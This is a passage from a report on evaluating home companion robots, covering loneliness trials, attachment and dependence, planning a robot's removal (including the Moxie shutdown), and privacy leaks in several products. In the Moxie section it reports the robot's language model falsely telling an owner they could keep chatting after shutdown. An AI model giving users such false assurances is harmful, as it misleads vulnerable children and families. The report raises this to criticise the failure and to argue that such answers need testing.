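The best evidence from homes is a randomised trial of BOCCO emo, a small talking robot, reported by Murayama and Takase (2025) in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*. They recruited 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in and around Tokyo. Half got the robot for four weeks and the rest were offered it afterwards. Among the 68 who finished, loneliness fell by 3.7 points with the robot and by 0.6 without it. The robot's effect was about 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9), less than the 7 points Murayama and Takase had treated as a meaningful difference when planning the trial. Depression fell slightly more with the robot, but the difference could have been chance.

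Participants left voice messages for BOCCO emo, human operators working in shifts around the clock wrote the replies, and the robot spoke them. Murayama and Takase expect the findings to apply to automatic robots too, because users of both describe similar experiences. That is a generous reading, since the trial cannot separate the effect of the robot from the effect of having a sympathetic person available at any hour.

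The group that had waited then got the robot for four weeks too. Murayama and Takase (2026), in *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, report that loneliness fell by 2.6 points on average across both groups. Since it fell by 3.7 points in the first group, it must have fallen by about 1.5 in the second. In their adjusted analysis, however, the first group improved less, so one of the figures may need checking. People who started out lonelier improved more, but Murayama and Takase warn that regression to the mean may explain part of this.

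A smaller South Korean study, *Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* (2026), lasted longer, at two months. According to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, changes in isolation, loneliness and depression were significantly better in the 30 people with a care robot than in the 30 without. The review describes people as "allocated" to groups, which need not mean at random. Season is an unlikely explanation, since both groups lived through the same two months. But in the 2022 Hyodol study the benefit was still present at three months, so a two-month study would have ended too early to see it fade.

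Pooled results suggest that before-and-after studies overstate the robots' benefits. Satake and colleagues found too few good controlled studies to combine, so they pooled before-and-after changes among people who had a robot or another talking device. Depression improved by 0.46 standard deviations. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) pooled only randomised trials and found an improvement of 0.25 in depression and no reliable effect on loneliness. The two reviews cover different studies, and some of the trials tested computer exercises rather than robots, so the comparison is only suggestive. None of the randomised trials lasted more than 12 weeks.

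In contrast, *Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) combined 19 studies of loneliness and found larger effects in those with control groups than in those without. It also found smaller effects among people in their own homes than among people in institutions, which may partly explain the result, because many of the controlled trials took place in care facilities. The type of robot may also matter. Of the four controlled robot studies in *Digital bridges to social connection*, the two with robotic pets in long-term care showed an effect on loneliness and the two with conversational robots did not. A company that sells a talking robot for private homes should therefore not rely on results from robotic pets in nursing homes.

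### Choosing a comparison

Three designs can separate the robot's effect from the other causes of change.

| Design | Deals with | Leaves open | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised waiting list | Regression to the mean, season, changes in health | Attention and hope; anything after the wait ends | Companion robots for lonely people |
| Active comparison, such as phone calls or a tablet | All of these, and most of the effect of attention | Whether either option beats nothing | Reminder and coaching robots that a cheaper device might replace |
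| Repeated removal and return | Differences between people, slow decline | Benefits that build up slowly or outlast the robot | Functions that work at once; small groups of users |

A waiting-list comparison is easiest where a programme has more applicants than robots. A city with 100 robots and 200 applicants can draw lots to decide who gets a robot first. The wait has to last as long as the claimed benefit, because the comparison ends when the second group gets its robots. To test whether an improvement lasts six months, the city should measure both groups at the start and after three and six months, on the same dates and with the same interviewers, and include people who have sent their robots back. A six-month wait is harder to justify for someone with early dementia, who may lose the ability to learn to use the robot while waiting.

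In an active comparison, the group without the robot gets something else instead. BOCCO emo's operators could have sent the same replies to the other group by phone, which would have shown what the robot's body added. A trial of DART, the exercise system for anxious students, could give half of them the laptop without the Blossom robot, since the laptop already displays the exercises. A robot that does no better than a daily phone call may still be worth having if nobody can afford the calls, but the buyer should know that the calls would work at least as well.

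Such trials have to be large, because the comparison group improves too. Nagata and colleagues calculated that a future controlled trial of RoBoHoN would need 98 people per group to detect an effect on loneliness and 38 for depression, before allowing for dropout. They based this on changes in people who all had a robot, so the true effects are probably smaller and the trial would probably need more people. With the effect size of 0.25 that Gou and colleagues found for depression, the same calculation gives about 250 per group. If a phone call achieved half that effect, a trial would need about 1,000 people per group to show that the robot was better.

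In a care-home study described in *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, loneliness fell by a similar amount with a robot dog and with visits from a real one. This result is encouraging for the robot, but it doesn't show that the two are equally good, because a study this small could easily miss a moderate advantage for either dog.

Repeatedly removing and returning the robot needs far fewer people, because each person serves as her own comparison. With the R2, the evaluator can leave the robot in place and switch only its reminders on and off. Over 12 weeks, a coin toss decides which week in each pair has reminders, and a dispenser records when the user takes her tablets. If the reminders did nothing, the chance that she would take more tablets in the reminder week of all six pairs would be at most 1 in 64. Slow decline matters little, because each comparison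 is between neighbouring weeks. If a missed dose could be dangerous, someone should phone her in the weeks without reminders, and the test then compares the robot's reminders with phone calls.

The design works badly for coaching. A student who has learned from Blossom how to calm herself will still know how when the robot is away, so the weeks without it will look as good as the weeks with it. The design also works badly for loneliness, because loneliness may take weeks to change and some people are upset when a companion disappears.

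A team may never find 250 people with dementia or psychosis for each group, so the only practical way to test a reminder or a morning greeting may be to turn that one function off and on repeatedly. A reset counter confused P4, so the team should keep the same unit in the same place, with its settings and day count intact, throughout the test.

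## Check for emotional dependence and plan the robot's removal

Every user of a home robot eventually loses it, whether because the trial ends, a motor wears out, the city stops paying or the maker goes bankrupt. Some hardly notice, while others grieve. Evaluators need to find out during the trial which users the loss would hurt, and plan how to remove the robot with as little harm to them as possible.

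### Liking, use, attachment and dependence

Liking, frequent use, attachment and emotional dependence are different things, though people who write about companion robots often treat them as one. Liking is an attitude, meaning the person enjoys the robot or speaks well of it. Frequent use is a behaviour, which logs can record. Attachment is a tie to one robot that the person seeks out for comfort and security. Emotional dependence is reliance on the robot for comfort or company to the point that its absence causes distress or its presence displaces other support.

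Any of these can occur without the others. A woman may answer the R2 four times a day because it reminds her to take her tablets, and feel nothing for it. A man depends on his robot without being attached to it if he cannot fall asleep without its voice but would sleep as well with any other unit of the same model. Another woman may turn to her robot whenever she is upset, yet cope while it is away for repair by ringing her sister instead.

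Emotional dependence is the only one of the four that belongs in the hazard table. If a maker reports that users love the robot or talk to it for two hours a day, we don't know whether they depend on it.

### Khan and Blagrove's four questions

*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) offers the strictest test of a person's bond with a robot. It starts from the psychologist Mary Ainsworth's account, in which an affectional bond lasts, is specific to one figure, matters emotionally, makes the person want to be near that figure and causes distress at involuntary separation. The bond is an attachment only if the person also seeks comfort from the figure when threatened (a safe haven) and explores more confidently when the figure is available (a secure base).

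Khan and Blagrove add a separate kind of tie, the affective social bond, in which a particular partner measurably changes the person's bodily state, for example by reducing their response to stress. They ask four questions about any person and robot. The last column of the table is a judgement about what an ordinary home trial could do.

| Question | Evidence it demands | What a home trial could manage |
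|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a tie? | Contact that lasts beyond the first few weeks and that the person seeks voluntarily; distress during a real interruption; the person's word that the robot matters | Logs over several months, phone calls during outages, one interview question |
| 2. Is it a tie to this robot? | A choice between the person's own robot and a matched one, ideally identical except for their shared history | Lend an identical unit during a repair and see whether she takes to it |
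| 3. What does the robot regulate? | Stress, sleep or another bodily measure with and without the robot, against a suitable control | A wrist-worn sleep monitor |
| 4. Does it provide security? | Whether the person seeks it out under stress, or keeps at a hard task for longer when it is available | A difficult puzzle and a camera, for people who agree |

Researchers need positive answers to questions 1, 2 and 4 to claim an attachment, and to questions 1, 2 and 3 to claim an affective social bond. With fewer positive answers, they should use a weaker label, such as "affectional tie" when only the answer to question 1 is positive. They should also report "not tested" separately from "not met".

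The second question is easier to answer for robots than for animals, because an engineer can copy one robot's memory into another. A person could choose between her own robot, the same robot with its memory wiped and an identical unit with the copied memory. If she prefers her own robot to the copy, she is attached to that particular robot, but if she likes the copy just as much, she is attached to a character that any identical unit can reproduce. The provider would then know whether a replacement could ever comfort her.

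Khan and Blagrove applied the questions to published work, and none of the studies in their sample demonstrated an attachment or an affective social bond. One study with "social bonds" in its title asked children to pick a word for how close they felt to a robot, and the children who chose "acquaintance" or "stranger" were mainly those whose robot had malfunctioned. Another asked 16 people whether they felt a bond after two speeches of under three minutes each. The best evidence on stress came from a care house where hormone measurements improved in the month after two robotic seals arrived, but the residents shared the seals and there was no comparison group.

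The studies are sorted less strictly than the rules require. Question 1 requires distress at a real interruption, yet families who kept a reading robot for four years are classified as having an affectional tie although no interruption occurred. A five-month study of a robot in a toddlers' classroom, with no interruption either, is labelled "no relationship to classify". The classroom study also did not examine whether the robot mattered to the children, which may explain the difference. But the label suggests that the children had no tie, which the study did not test.

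### The case for a looser definition

Mitchell and Jeon, whose review of 30 studies Khan and Blagrove discuss, deliberately do not apply Ainsworth's criteria to robots. They define human–robot attachment as an emotional bond that grows through prolonged interaction, a unique robot identity and effective communication. Because most ties between people and robots are weak, they argue, a definition limited to the deepest relationships would leave researchers with almost nothing to study. They prefer a continuous scale from weak to strong.

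A scale is also practical, because a questionnaire takes ten minutes and an evaluator can repeat it every few months to see whether the score rises. Khan and Blagrove reply that the parts of a relationship do not change together, so a single score can hide which part has changed. They would give weak ties their own names. They also note that all 30 studies relied on people's own accounts, and that 16 lasted less than a day.

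The looser definition is safer for screening users for possible harm, because a woman who would be miserable without her robot needs help whether or not she passes a test with an identical copy. A company that claims its robot gives people security should have to meet the stricter one. Neither definition covers the second half of emotional dependence, the displacement of other support. A user's answers to Khan and Blagrove's four questions don't show whether she has stopped seeing her friends, so the evaluator has to measure human contact separately.

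### Thirteen people lose their RoBoHoN

Only a few researchers have taken a robot away from vulnerable people at home and followed what happened. Yamazaki and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults*, did so with 13 people near Osaka, whose average age was 83. Eleven were women, and all lived alone, one of them in a private room in a nursing home. The study was about people with cognitive decline, but only three of the 12 who took a standard 30-point test scored below 24, a common cut-off for impairment. The first five participants are the same ages as the five women in the RoBoHoN trial by Figueroa and colleagues, so the two studies probably share participants.

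Each person had a RoBoHoN for 32 to 134 days. On the day the team took it away, and again two months later, participants answered a 30-item questionnaire about close relationships, in one version about people and another about robots. One item in the robot version was about worrying that robots would abandon them. Participants also rated a few statements from 1 to 5. At two months, the team interviewed them and a relative or carer.

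Two months after the robot left, participants still felt close to it, with an average rating of 4.62 compared with 4.69 on the day it left. The average and spread of the first ratings imply that all 13 people answered 4 or 5. Because their answers were so similar, this question cannot identify who will suffer when the robot is removed.

On the relationship questionnaire, participants were more comfortable depending on the robot than on other people. Yamazaki and colleagues suggest that people at ease with a robot may withdraw from others, or that the security it gives them may help them open up. Participant 2 said she had become less shy and stayed that way after the robot was removed. The study does not show which outcome is more common.

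In the interviews, participants said how long they had felt lonely after the robot left:

| How long they felt lonely | People | Days they had had the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 107 |
| One day to one week | 9 | 32 to 128 |
| A month or more | 3 | 120, 120 and 134 |

All three people who were lonely for a month or more after the robot was removed had kept it for at least 120 days. None of the eight people who had it for less time was lonely for more than a week. Longer stays may make removal harder, but this pattern was found after the fact in 13 people, and the other two, who had the robot for more than 120 days, recovered within a week.

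Participant 3, one of the three, still thought of the robot about seven times a day, and a neighbour lent her a talking thermometer in the shape of an animal as a substitute. Participant 6, who had no relatives, was still lonely after two months. She had screamed and yelled daily before the robot came, and after it was removed she screamed more often than before, especially at night. A carer realised only then that talking to the robot had kept her quiet. The carer advised against bringing it back, for fear that a second loss would make things worse. While the robot was there, Participant 6 had also become more aggressive towards certain residents, apparently because she felt it was on her side.

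None of the 13 regretted having had the robot, and some kept habits it had encouraged, such as opening the curtains on time. One family was relieved when the robot left, because the participant had been worrying about when it would next speak.

The ratings and interviews seem inconsistent. Nine people said their loneliness had passed within a week, yet the average rating of "I feel lonely" rose from 1.77 on the day of removal to 2.77 two months later. Participants may have returned to normal after some relief, if they scored about 2.8 before they had a robot, or losing it may have left them lonelier than they would otherwise have been, if they scored about 1.8. We cannot tell which happened because the team had not measured everyone's loneliness beforehand and had no comparison group.

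The sample leaves out some people who might have taken removal hardest. Three others bought their own RoBoHoN when theirs was due to be removed, and the team excluded them because there was no absence to study. The sample is also small. Three of the 13 people (23%) were lonely for a month or more, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 54%. If a city's users resembled these, withdrawing 1,000 robots could leave anywhere from 50 to 540 people lonely for that long.

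### A friend who left, and a phone by the bed

When a robot is removed, people may miss what it connected them to. *Living with a robot at home* (Hung, Case and colleagues, 2026) describes five care homes in British Columbia that used 20 telepresence robots, which are video screens on wheels that relatives steer from elsewhere. A relative could drive one to a resident's window and watch the sunset with her. One of the 18 residents with dementia who were interviewed was sad when the study ended. "I have a friend and he left," the resident said, adding that it had been good to see people through him.

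Another resident had enjoyed the same kind of visits but did not mind losing the robot, because he could still ring his family from his bedside phone, as he usually did. Hung and colleagues do not count how many residents reacted in each way, and care homes have staff nearby, so their findings are only a rough guide to private homes. But for each user, an evaluator can ask what the robot does that nothing else in the home does, and arrange a substitute before it is removed. The resident who lost her friend might have needed someone to set up another way of seeing her family. Hung and colleagues also ask whether the user, the care home or the supplier should pay to keep a useful robot after a study, but they leave the question open.

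### Measure before, during and without

To avoid the gap in Yamazaki and colleagues' study, the team should measure each person before the robot arrives, while it is there and during any time without it. Suppose a woman sleeps six hours a night before the robot arrives and seven with it. If she goes back to six during a week without it, she has lost a benefit. If she drops to five, she is worse off than before it arrived, which is a sign of dependence.

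Khan and Blagrove expect the second result where a real bond has formed, because the body comes to depend on the partner's presence. They infer this from research on people and animals, and studies of robots have hardly tested it. They also warn that a user may truthfully say she just enjoys the robot, not knowing that her sleep has come to depend on it. Neither a usage log nor a mood questionnaire would show this.

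| Check | When | What should prompt a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Human contact (visits, calls, outings) | Four weeks before installation, then four weeks in every twelve | A fall of a third or more |
| Sleep | Two weeks before, two weeks in every twelve, and nights without the robot | Worse without the robot than before it came |
| Loneliness | Before, every three months, and two months after removal | A higher score than before installation |
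| Carer's or observer's report | Weekly | Turning down outings to stay with the robot; distress at night; relatives who visit less because the robot is there |
| Questions about absence | Every three months | No answer to "Who would you talk to if it were away?" |
| Real interruptions | Within a day of each | Searching, crying or refusing meals |

The number of human contacts a user has varies by chance. A woman who averages nine contacts a week will have about 36 in four weeks. If contacts come at random and nothing has changed, a later four-week count will be at least a third lower than the first in about 5% of homes at each check, and at least half lower in less than 1%. So a fall of a third should lead to a phone call asking why, and a fall of half to a visit. The reason may be a friend's death or cold weather. If her daughter has stopped ringing because she thinks the robot is company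 enough, the robot is displacing support even though the user has done nothing differently.

Asking people how they would feel without the robot is the weakest check, because people predict their own feelings poorly. It may also do some harm. Khan and Blagrove warn that repeatedly asking someone about her relationship with a robot may strengthen it, so the interviewer can ask these questions every few months, among others about friends, food and the neighbours.

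Carers should answer separately from users, because they see things that users do not report. Some people play down their grief for a machine because they expect others to laugh at it. But carers can also miss how lonely someone feels. In Yamazaki and colleagues' study, relatives and staff rated participants' loneliness only slightly higher two months after removal, while the participants' own ratings rose by a full point.

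Breakdowns provide much of the evidence about how users cope without the robot. If outages of more than a day occur at random and average three per home over a six-month trial, 95% of homes will have at least one. Someone should phone within a day and ask what the user did instead and how she slept. If she was upset, the caller needs to find out why, because any broken appliance can be upsetting. A phone alarm would help if she missed the reminders, but not if she had nobody to say good night to.

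In homes that have had no outage, the team can agree on short planned breaks with the user. The first might last an afternoon, the next a day and the third a weekend, each going ahead only if the previous one went well. The user should know when the robot is coming back and be able to end a break early by asking. Someone else should take over reminders and any emergency function during each break.

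### When the test causes the harm

Khan and Blagrove argue strongly against deliberately taking robots away from children, care-home residents and older people who need help, as those planned breaks would. They recommend studying interruptions that happen anyway, or people who are less vulnerable. A brief trial is unlikely to upset anyone, but we also learn little from it, because no bond has had time to form. Taking the robot away does the most damage in a trial long enough for one to form. Users also consent before they have formed a bond, so their consent cannot fully cover a separation months later.

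A planned break makes sense because the robot will fail at some point anyway, and a first separation is likely to be gentler on an afternoon with a carer on call than during a breakdown on a Saturday night. This applies only to people who can understand that the robot is coming back. For a young child, or a woman with dementia who cannot keep that in mind, the break is simply a loss. With them, the team should rely on interruptions that happen anyway, such as breakdowns. It should ask everyone else for consent again just before each planned break.

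The end of the trial separates the person from the robot, though teams often treat it as just collecting equipment. Yamazaki and colleagues suggest assessing each person before removing the robot. For those at risk, they suggest considering leaving it in place, or returning it if the person still wants it after a week. A team can offer this only if it has budgeted for not getting some robots back.

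Attachment may also be part of how a robot helps. A person who feels nothing for a companion robot has little reason to confide in it or get out of bed when it prompts them to. Yamazaki and colleagues write that emotional involvement may be necessary for a robot to support older people, and they doubt that the distress of losing it outweighs the good. Participant 3's daughter, who knew that the robot had no feelings, thought it narrow-minded to object that it deceives people. Khan and Blagrove, though strict about terms, also accept that a dependence can be benign and that competent adults may choose one.

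There is little evidence that the attachment itself helps people. Thirteen people were satisfied, but there was no comparison group, and a person may become attached because the robot helps her. If attachment is what helps, a provider who relies on it has a duty to keep the robot running, just as a doctor who starts a patient on certain drugs must not stop them overnight. Khan and Blagrove similarly conclude that once someone depends on a robot, the right response is continuity. They also warn that care institutions could cite residents' fondness for robots as a reason to cut staff.

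### The Moxie shutdown

Moxie, a $799 robot with an animated face, talked with children aged 5 to 10 about their lives. Its American maker, Embodied, promoted it especially for children with autism, anxiety and similar difficulties. According to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*, Moxie's conversation depended on a language model running on cloud servers that Embodied paid for, so the robot could not talk without the company.

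In early December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because an investor had pulled out of a funding round at the last minute. It told owners that the service would probably end within days and offered no refunds, except perhaps for orders from the previous 30 days, according to Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*. The company had apparently sent existing customers a link to a page of questions and answers, which mentioned a letter to help parents explain the news. Heise found no notice on the company's public website, where the shop listed Moxie as sold out.

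Parents filmed their children saying goodbye. One wrote, "Hope Embodied gives us a couple days to say goodbye" (from an article by the journalist Sara Harrison, quoted in Longreads, 2026). Others demanded refunds, and some offered to pay a much higher subscription or asked the company to publish its software. Marion Kern, a psychologist in Vienna, told Heise that any break in habit is a heavy strain for autistic people and can worsen their symptoms, so another robot would not be an effective substitute.

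One owner, Heather, asked her Moxie whether she should keep it on her shelf once it was off. It said yes, because "that way we can keep chatting and have fun together." The reply was kind but false. A language model composes Moxie's answers, so nobody at Embodied may have written this one, and nobody seems to have tested what the robot would say about its own shutdown. An adult can see the mistake, but a six-year-old might believe the reply and wait for the robot to talk again.

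On 20 December AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last-minute open-sourcing effort* reported a rescue plan, and Embodied kept its servers running until 30 January 2025 instead of shutting them down within days. Former members of its technical team worked on OpenMoxie, a program that owners could run on a computer at home in place of the company's servers. Techdirt's *Embodied Is Actually Trying To Release ‘Moxie’ Robots* reproduced a company notice that described OpenMoxie as a way for owners, or "technically inclined individuals", to maintain basic functions.

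Moxie also needed a final update, which it could download only while the old servers were still running. In a forum thread, *Moxie Christmas Miracle*, one owner described an update that reached 10% and dropped back to zero, and another could not connect and concluded, "I must be too late." Families had about eight weeks from the first announcement to the end of the service, but at first they believed they had only days, and to keep the robot talking they then had to run a server.

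### Two studies of the shutdown

In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) analysed Embodied's public statements and users' online reactions, and found that the company had missed chances to prepare families for the last conversations. They write that companies carefully design a robot's first days in a home so that a bond will form, but pay far less attention to its last days. Without a planned ending, parents had to comfort their child, do the technical work and work out how to explain what was happening. Cagiltay and colleagues recommend that makers design an ending that helps users detach. Online comments come from people who felt strongly enough to post, so they show what went wrong for some families but not how many.

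Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of children reacting to the shutdown and asked who was responsible for the children's distress and whether the service should have continued. Participants blamed the company most often, but also parents, developers, marketers and the government. Democrats tended to blame the company and favour government help, while Republicans put more weight on parents and market solutions. Opinion on continuing the service split almost evenly, with many unsure. Some opponents of continuing it said that a bankrupt company cannot pay for servers, while others thought it unhealthy for a child to rely on a robot or saw the loss as a life lesson.

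The 72 participants were not Moxie families, and they answered after watching four clips that the researchers had picked because the children in them were distressed. The study is evidence of public opinion, but only weak evidence of how children coped. The researchers' search found 11 separate videos about the shutdown, while Moxie had reached tens of thousands of families. Children who weren't upset are unlikely to appear on TikTok, so nobody knows what share were badly upset.

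The participants' suggestions are still useful for planning a removal. They wanted a gradual phase-out, a counsellor for the children, and a final software update that would keep basic functions working offline. One proposed that families pay $10 a month to keep the robots running. Yang and colleagues add that regulators could require a company to have insurance, or money held by an independent third party (escrow), before it may sell such a robot.

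### A removal plan to test before installation

Most of these measures are impossible to arrange once the money has run out, so the team should write the removal plan and try it before the first robot goes into a home.

| Part of the plan | What to have ready | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A removal date or minimum warning, and a named person to give it | The user, or the person who speaks for her, can say when and why the robot will go |
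| Goodbye | A short, true, scripted farewell and a quiet way of switching off | Five people like the intended users hear it and explain what will happen next |
| Offline functions | Reminders, stored phrases and music that need no server | Block the company's servers for a week in a test flat |
| Replacement | A second unit with the same voice, settings and history | Swap the units in the laboratory and look for differences |
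| Funds | Enough money to run the service for a year, held outside the company | Read the contract and ask the holder to confirm the sum |
| Support afterwards | Phone calls, and a substitute for each thing the robot did | Try each substitute while the robot is still there |

**Notice.** Pataranutaporn (2026) proposes designing chatbot companions with a planned end, so that users know from the start that they are finite. In a fixed-length trial, evaluators can mark the last day on the user's calendar when the robot arrives. For an open-ended service, a reasonable minimum might be one month's notice after a stay of a few months and three months' notice after a year or more. Khan and Blagrove point out that no law requires notice in proportion to how long someone has had the robot. A person with dementia may forget the news and be upset each time she hears it, so her carer should get the full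 notice and tell her a few days before the removal.

The way a robot moves as it switches off can upset people. In *It was Tragic*, a 2025 study of a robot's shutdown, participants associated an industrial robot's switching-off gesture with death, though the robot was nothing like a companion. A robot that slumps forward and closes its eyes is a poor choice for a child's bedroom. The team should script the farewell, and testers should then ask the robot awkward questions, such as whether being switched off will hurt or whether it is coming back. If the robot uses a language model, the team has to test those answers as it would test answers about self-harm.

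**Offline functions.** The engineer should block only the company's servers, restart the robot and leave it for a week. Switching off the router is not enough, because a robot may work without a network for a day and then fail to start until it has contacted those servers. If the plan relies on families installing something, as OpenMoxie did, people without technical training should try the installation. If eight out of ten relatives succeed, a programme with 1,000 robots would leave about 200 homes with a robot that doesn't work.

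A replacement robot of the same model may comfort someone who misses the conversation but do nothing for someone attached to her own robot. When Sony stopped repairing its AIBO robot dogs, some owners paid outside firms to keep theirs working rather than replace them (Khan and Blagrove), and others held mourning ceremonies (*Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, 2025). The team should therefore try to repair the original first, even if that means putting new electronics in the old shell. If the robot must be replaced, the team should check small details such as the day counter, which confused one woman in the RoBoHoN case series when it was reset.

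Copying all of the old robot's memory to its replacement is not always right. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) warns that a stored profile of the user can preserve outdated assumptions. The memory may include a reminder for a medicine the user no longer takes, or a habit of asking after a husband who has died, so a relative should go through it first. Major software updates also need care, because a robot that suddenly talks differently can feel like a different robot.

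Suppose servers and the language model for 1,000 robots cost $4 per robot each month, and a part-time engineer and a helpline together cost $8,000 a month. The total is $12,000 a month, or $144,000 for a year, which adds $144 to the price of each robot. A third party has to hold the money, because creditors may claim anything a bankrupt company still holds. The $10 monthly fee that Yang and colleagues' participant suggested would raise $10,000 a month if all 1,000 families paid, which is $2,000 less than the monthly cost.

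In Yamazaki and colleagues' study, most people's loneliness passed within a week of the robot's removal, so the first calls might come after two days and after a week, with later calls at one and two months to find people who are still struggling. The caller should have the user's scores from before installation, and ask about sleep, meals and visitors as well as the robot. Anyone still distressed after a month needs a visit from someone who can arrange company, such as a day centre or a befriending scheme. Returning the robot is sensible only if it can stay, because otherwise the user will lose it again.

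Making four 15-minute calls to each of 1,000 users takes 1,000 hours, or about two months of work for three full-time staff, not counting any visits.

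## Test privacy and security in a lived-in home

The stored memory that makes a replacement robot feel familiar is also a record of the user's life at home, and strangers may be able to read it. An evaluator has to find out where the record goes, who can read it at each step and when it is deleted.

### From the microphone to the family's phone

Makers rarely publish enough to trace a robot's data from end to end, but outsiders have seen much of the route for Bondu, the soft toy in Common Sense Media's tests. Like a talking robot, Bondu has a microphone, a network connection and a language model. In January 2026 two security researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, found that strangers could open the company's internal console. *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (Thacker, 2026) lists what was visible there. The table traces one remark by a child, such as "Grandma's in hospital", and adds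 the research team that a trial would involve.

| Step | What it holds | Who can read it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone | The child's voice and any other voice nearby | Nobody live, since Thacker found no way to listen in | Moments |
| Speech recognition | A recording | Bondu, and any outside speech service it uses | Bondu deletes recordings after a set period, whose length Thacker does not give |
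| Language model | The remark, plus the child's profile and earlier conversations | OpenAI and Google, whose models the toy used | Depends on Bondu's contracts with them |
| Company log | Transcripts, the child's name and birth date, relatives' names | All of Bondu's staff | Not public |
| Research team | Whatever the consent form allows | Everyone the form names | Until the date on the form |
| Family app | Transcripts and alerts | Parents, and anyone who can unlock their phones | Not public |

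The toy sends earlier conversations to the language model as background, so a remark from March may go to OpenAI or Google again in June with an unrelated question. A supplier's promise not to store anything gives less protection if the maker keeps sending the same history. Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot* reports that Embodied, which made Moxie, said neither Google nor OpenAI stored the children's information, and advised parents to read both companies' policies.

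Encryption protects data only at some of these steps. Embodied's *Privacy policy* describes separate encrypted databases and a recovery key that the company could not see. But Embodied filtered OpenAI's answers before Moxie spoke them, so its software must have handled at least those answers in readable form. An evaluator who is told that data is encrypted should ask at which steps it is encrypted.

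Bondu's website promised that access to personal data was "strictly limited to authorized core team members". Thacker found that everyone at the company shared customer support, so everyone had access. Hassan (2026), a US senator, put the two statements side by side in a letter to the company. Both can be true in a small firm, so an evaluator should ask how many people have access and what their job titles are.

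An older user may object most to a relative seeing her data. ElliQ's maker launched an app in January 2025 that lets carers manage and monitor the robot remotely, according to The Robot Report's *Intuition Robotics launches ElliQ Caregiver Solution for remote home care* (2025). Berlinger et al. (2026) write that ElliQ can track medicines and notify a carer when the user feels unwell, but cannot access financial data. A woman may be glad that her daughter hears about a fever but furious that she also hears about a skipped tablet.

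### What months of data give away

Every morning ElliQ asks Anthony Niemiec how he slept (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Forget Gen Z*). One answer of "badly" means little. But if someone normally sleeps badly one night in five, 12 or more bad nights in a month would happen by chance only about one month in a hundred. Anyone who saw that many in the log could reasonably suspect pain, illness or low mood.

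A log can reveal when someone is out even if it contains no speech. Suppose a woman normally misses the R2's eleven o'clock reminder one day in ten. The chance that she would miss it eight Thursdays in a row by accident is one in 100 million, so she must be out on Thursday mornings, which would be useful to a burglar. A second voice every Sunday shows that she has a regular visitor. If that visitor is her son and the voice stops in October, the log also contains private information about him.

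For *Rules for Robots*, Xi and Oehlberg (2026) worked with six people aged 71 to 82 on privacy rules for social robots. One of them, John, wrote a story about a man who walks in the woods with his robot and names the trees. When an old friend asks the robot how it helps the man, it mentions that he has begun to misname the trees, a sign of memory loss that nobody could have diagnosed from one walk.

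Some makers reserve the right to collect such information directly. Miko's privacy policy allowed the company to collect data on users' "emotional states" and to keep biometric data for up to three years after a user's last visit, according to a letter from Senator Blackburn's office (2026). A privacy review based on a one-week pilot will therefore understate how much information the same robot exposes in a year.

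### Leaks in 2026

Four cases became public in 2026, two involving talking toys and two involving robot vacuum cleaners, which have the cameras and maps that a mobile social robot also needs.

| Product | What outsiders could reach | Scale | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bondu toy | Transcripts, names, birth dates, approximate location; control of software updates | More than 50,000 transcripts | Console offline 10 minutes after a full report; other flaws fixed by the next day |
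| Miko 3 robot | Its spoken replies to children since December 2025 | Thousands of conversations, perhaps tens of thousands | Took the files down after two senators wrote |
| DJI Romo vacuum | Live camera and microphone, floor plans | Nearly 7,000 robots in 24 countries | Replied within 24 hours; gap closed by 11 February |
| Shark vacuums | Live camera, home maps, wifi passwords | About 674,000 robots responding | Fixed on 20 July, about four months after the first report |

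The Bondu transcript count comes from Hassan's letter, which also asked how many children the flaw affected. The Miko leak contained only the robot's side of each conversation, but this often included children's names and details of what they had talked about, according to *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, from Senator Blumenthal's office.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported the scale of the DJI case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1389* dates DJI's automatic patch to 8 February, and Keller writes that the flaw was definitely fixed by 11 February. According to Keller, The Verge had checked the flaw and criticised DJI for initially claiming that it had discovered the problem in January.

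Rogerson (2026) reports in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* that a researcher saw 1.5 million serial numbers in one region in 24 hours, and that about 674,000 of the robots responded to a test command. The researcher did not break into them individually, and the review site Vacuum Wars found no public evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Bondu also checked its access records and found no visitors except the two researchers. These are counts of people at risk, and nobody has shown that a criminal spied on any of them.

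Makers fixed the flaws at very different speeds. Bondu did so ten minutes after its chief executive got the full report, but Margolis had emailed the support team two hours earlier, on a Saturday, and then had to find the chief executive on LinkedIn. Shark's maker had the report in March, and the researcher published it in July after concluding that the flaw was still there. An evaluator can easily test how quickly a maker responds by emailing a harmless question to its security address on a Saturday and timing the reply.

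Thacker examined Bondu only because a neighbour who had ordered two asked him if they were safe. Probably no outsider has checked most home robots in this way, so the absence of a reported leak is weak evidence of security. The security firm IOActive (2026) tested three consumer robots and found that none had the basic protections, such as encryption, that it had recommended in 2017. Language models may add to the problem. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 250 papers which concluded that replacing a robot's older speech and perception software with language models increases the risk of data leaks.

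### When consent goes out of date

A signed consent form covers the robot and the household as they are on the day of signing. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) goes further and treats using the service as acknowledgement that the user has read and agreed to the policy. Under those terms, a woman with dementia accepts the policy when she answers her robot's "good morning", though she may never have seen it.

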